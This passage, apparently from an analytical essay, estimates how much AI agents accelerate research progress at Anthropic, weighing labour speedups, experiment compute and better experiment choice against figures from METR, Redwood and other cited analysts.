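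Better choices of experiments might close the gap. If a company gained as much on all its experiments as the best model did in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the effect would be like having 2.3 times the experiment compute. Together with a labour speedup of 1.82, that would make research about twice as fast and give a progress speedup of roughly 1.7. The gain is probably smaller in practice, since many research problems have no automatic score, but even a gain equivalent to 1.3 times the compute would raise the progress speedup to nearly 1.4.

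Some of the speedup may also have come from inputs other than AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments may still have grown faster. By Redwood's formula, having twice as much experiment compute as the old trend predicted would make progress about 1.24 times as fast. Faster hiring would also speed up progress, and one of METR's interviewees thought it had.

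If the true acceleration is 1.4, the estimated labour speedups leave little of it unexplained. If AI caused 80% of it, the progress speedup would be 1.3, which requires a labour speedup of about 1.95. That is only slightly above the 1.82 from the public evidence, and below Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 for Anthropic in the second quarter.

A progress speedup of 1.6 therefore seems plausible for Anthropic if its agents are considerably better than the public evidence on coding suggests, or if they also improve the choice of experiments. A speedup of 2 from AI alone would require large gains in analysis and coordination that nobody outside the company has seen. That speedup is even harder to reach because the models METR measured came from a whole year of work, much of it done with weaker agents than Anthropic had in October.

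Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if extra labour has already doubled progress, scarce chips can't be as strict a limit as some economists believe, although they may become one later. But if better-chosen experiments, more chips or reasoning training caused much of the doubling, chips may limit research as much as those economists think. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

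Anthropic's redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would be a more direct test than benchmark scores. By Redwood's method, a progress speedup of 1.6 requires algorithms to improve about 1.9 times as fast as they would without AI, and a speedup of 2 requires them to improve 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic could publish that ratio without revealing any of the algorithms.
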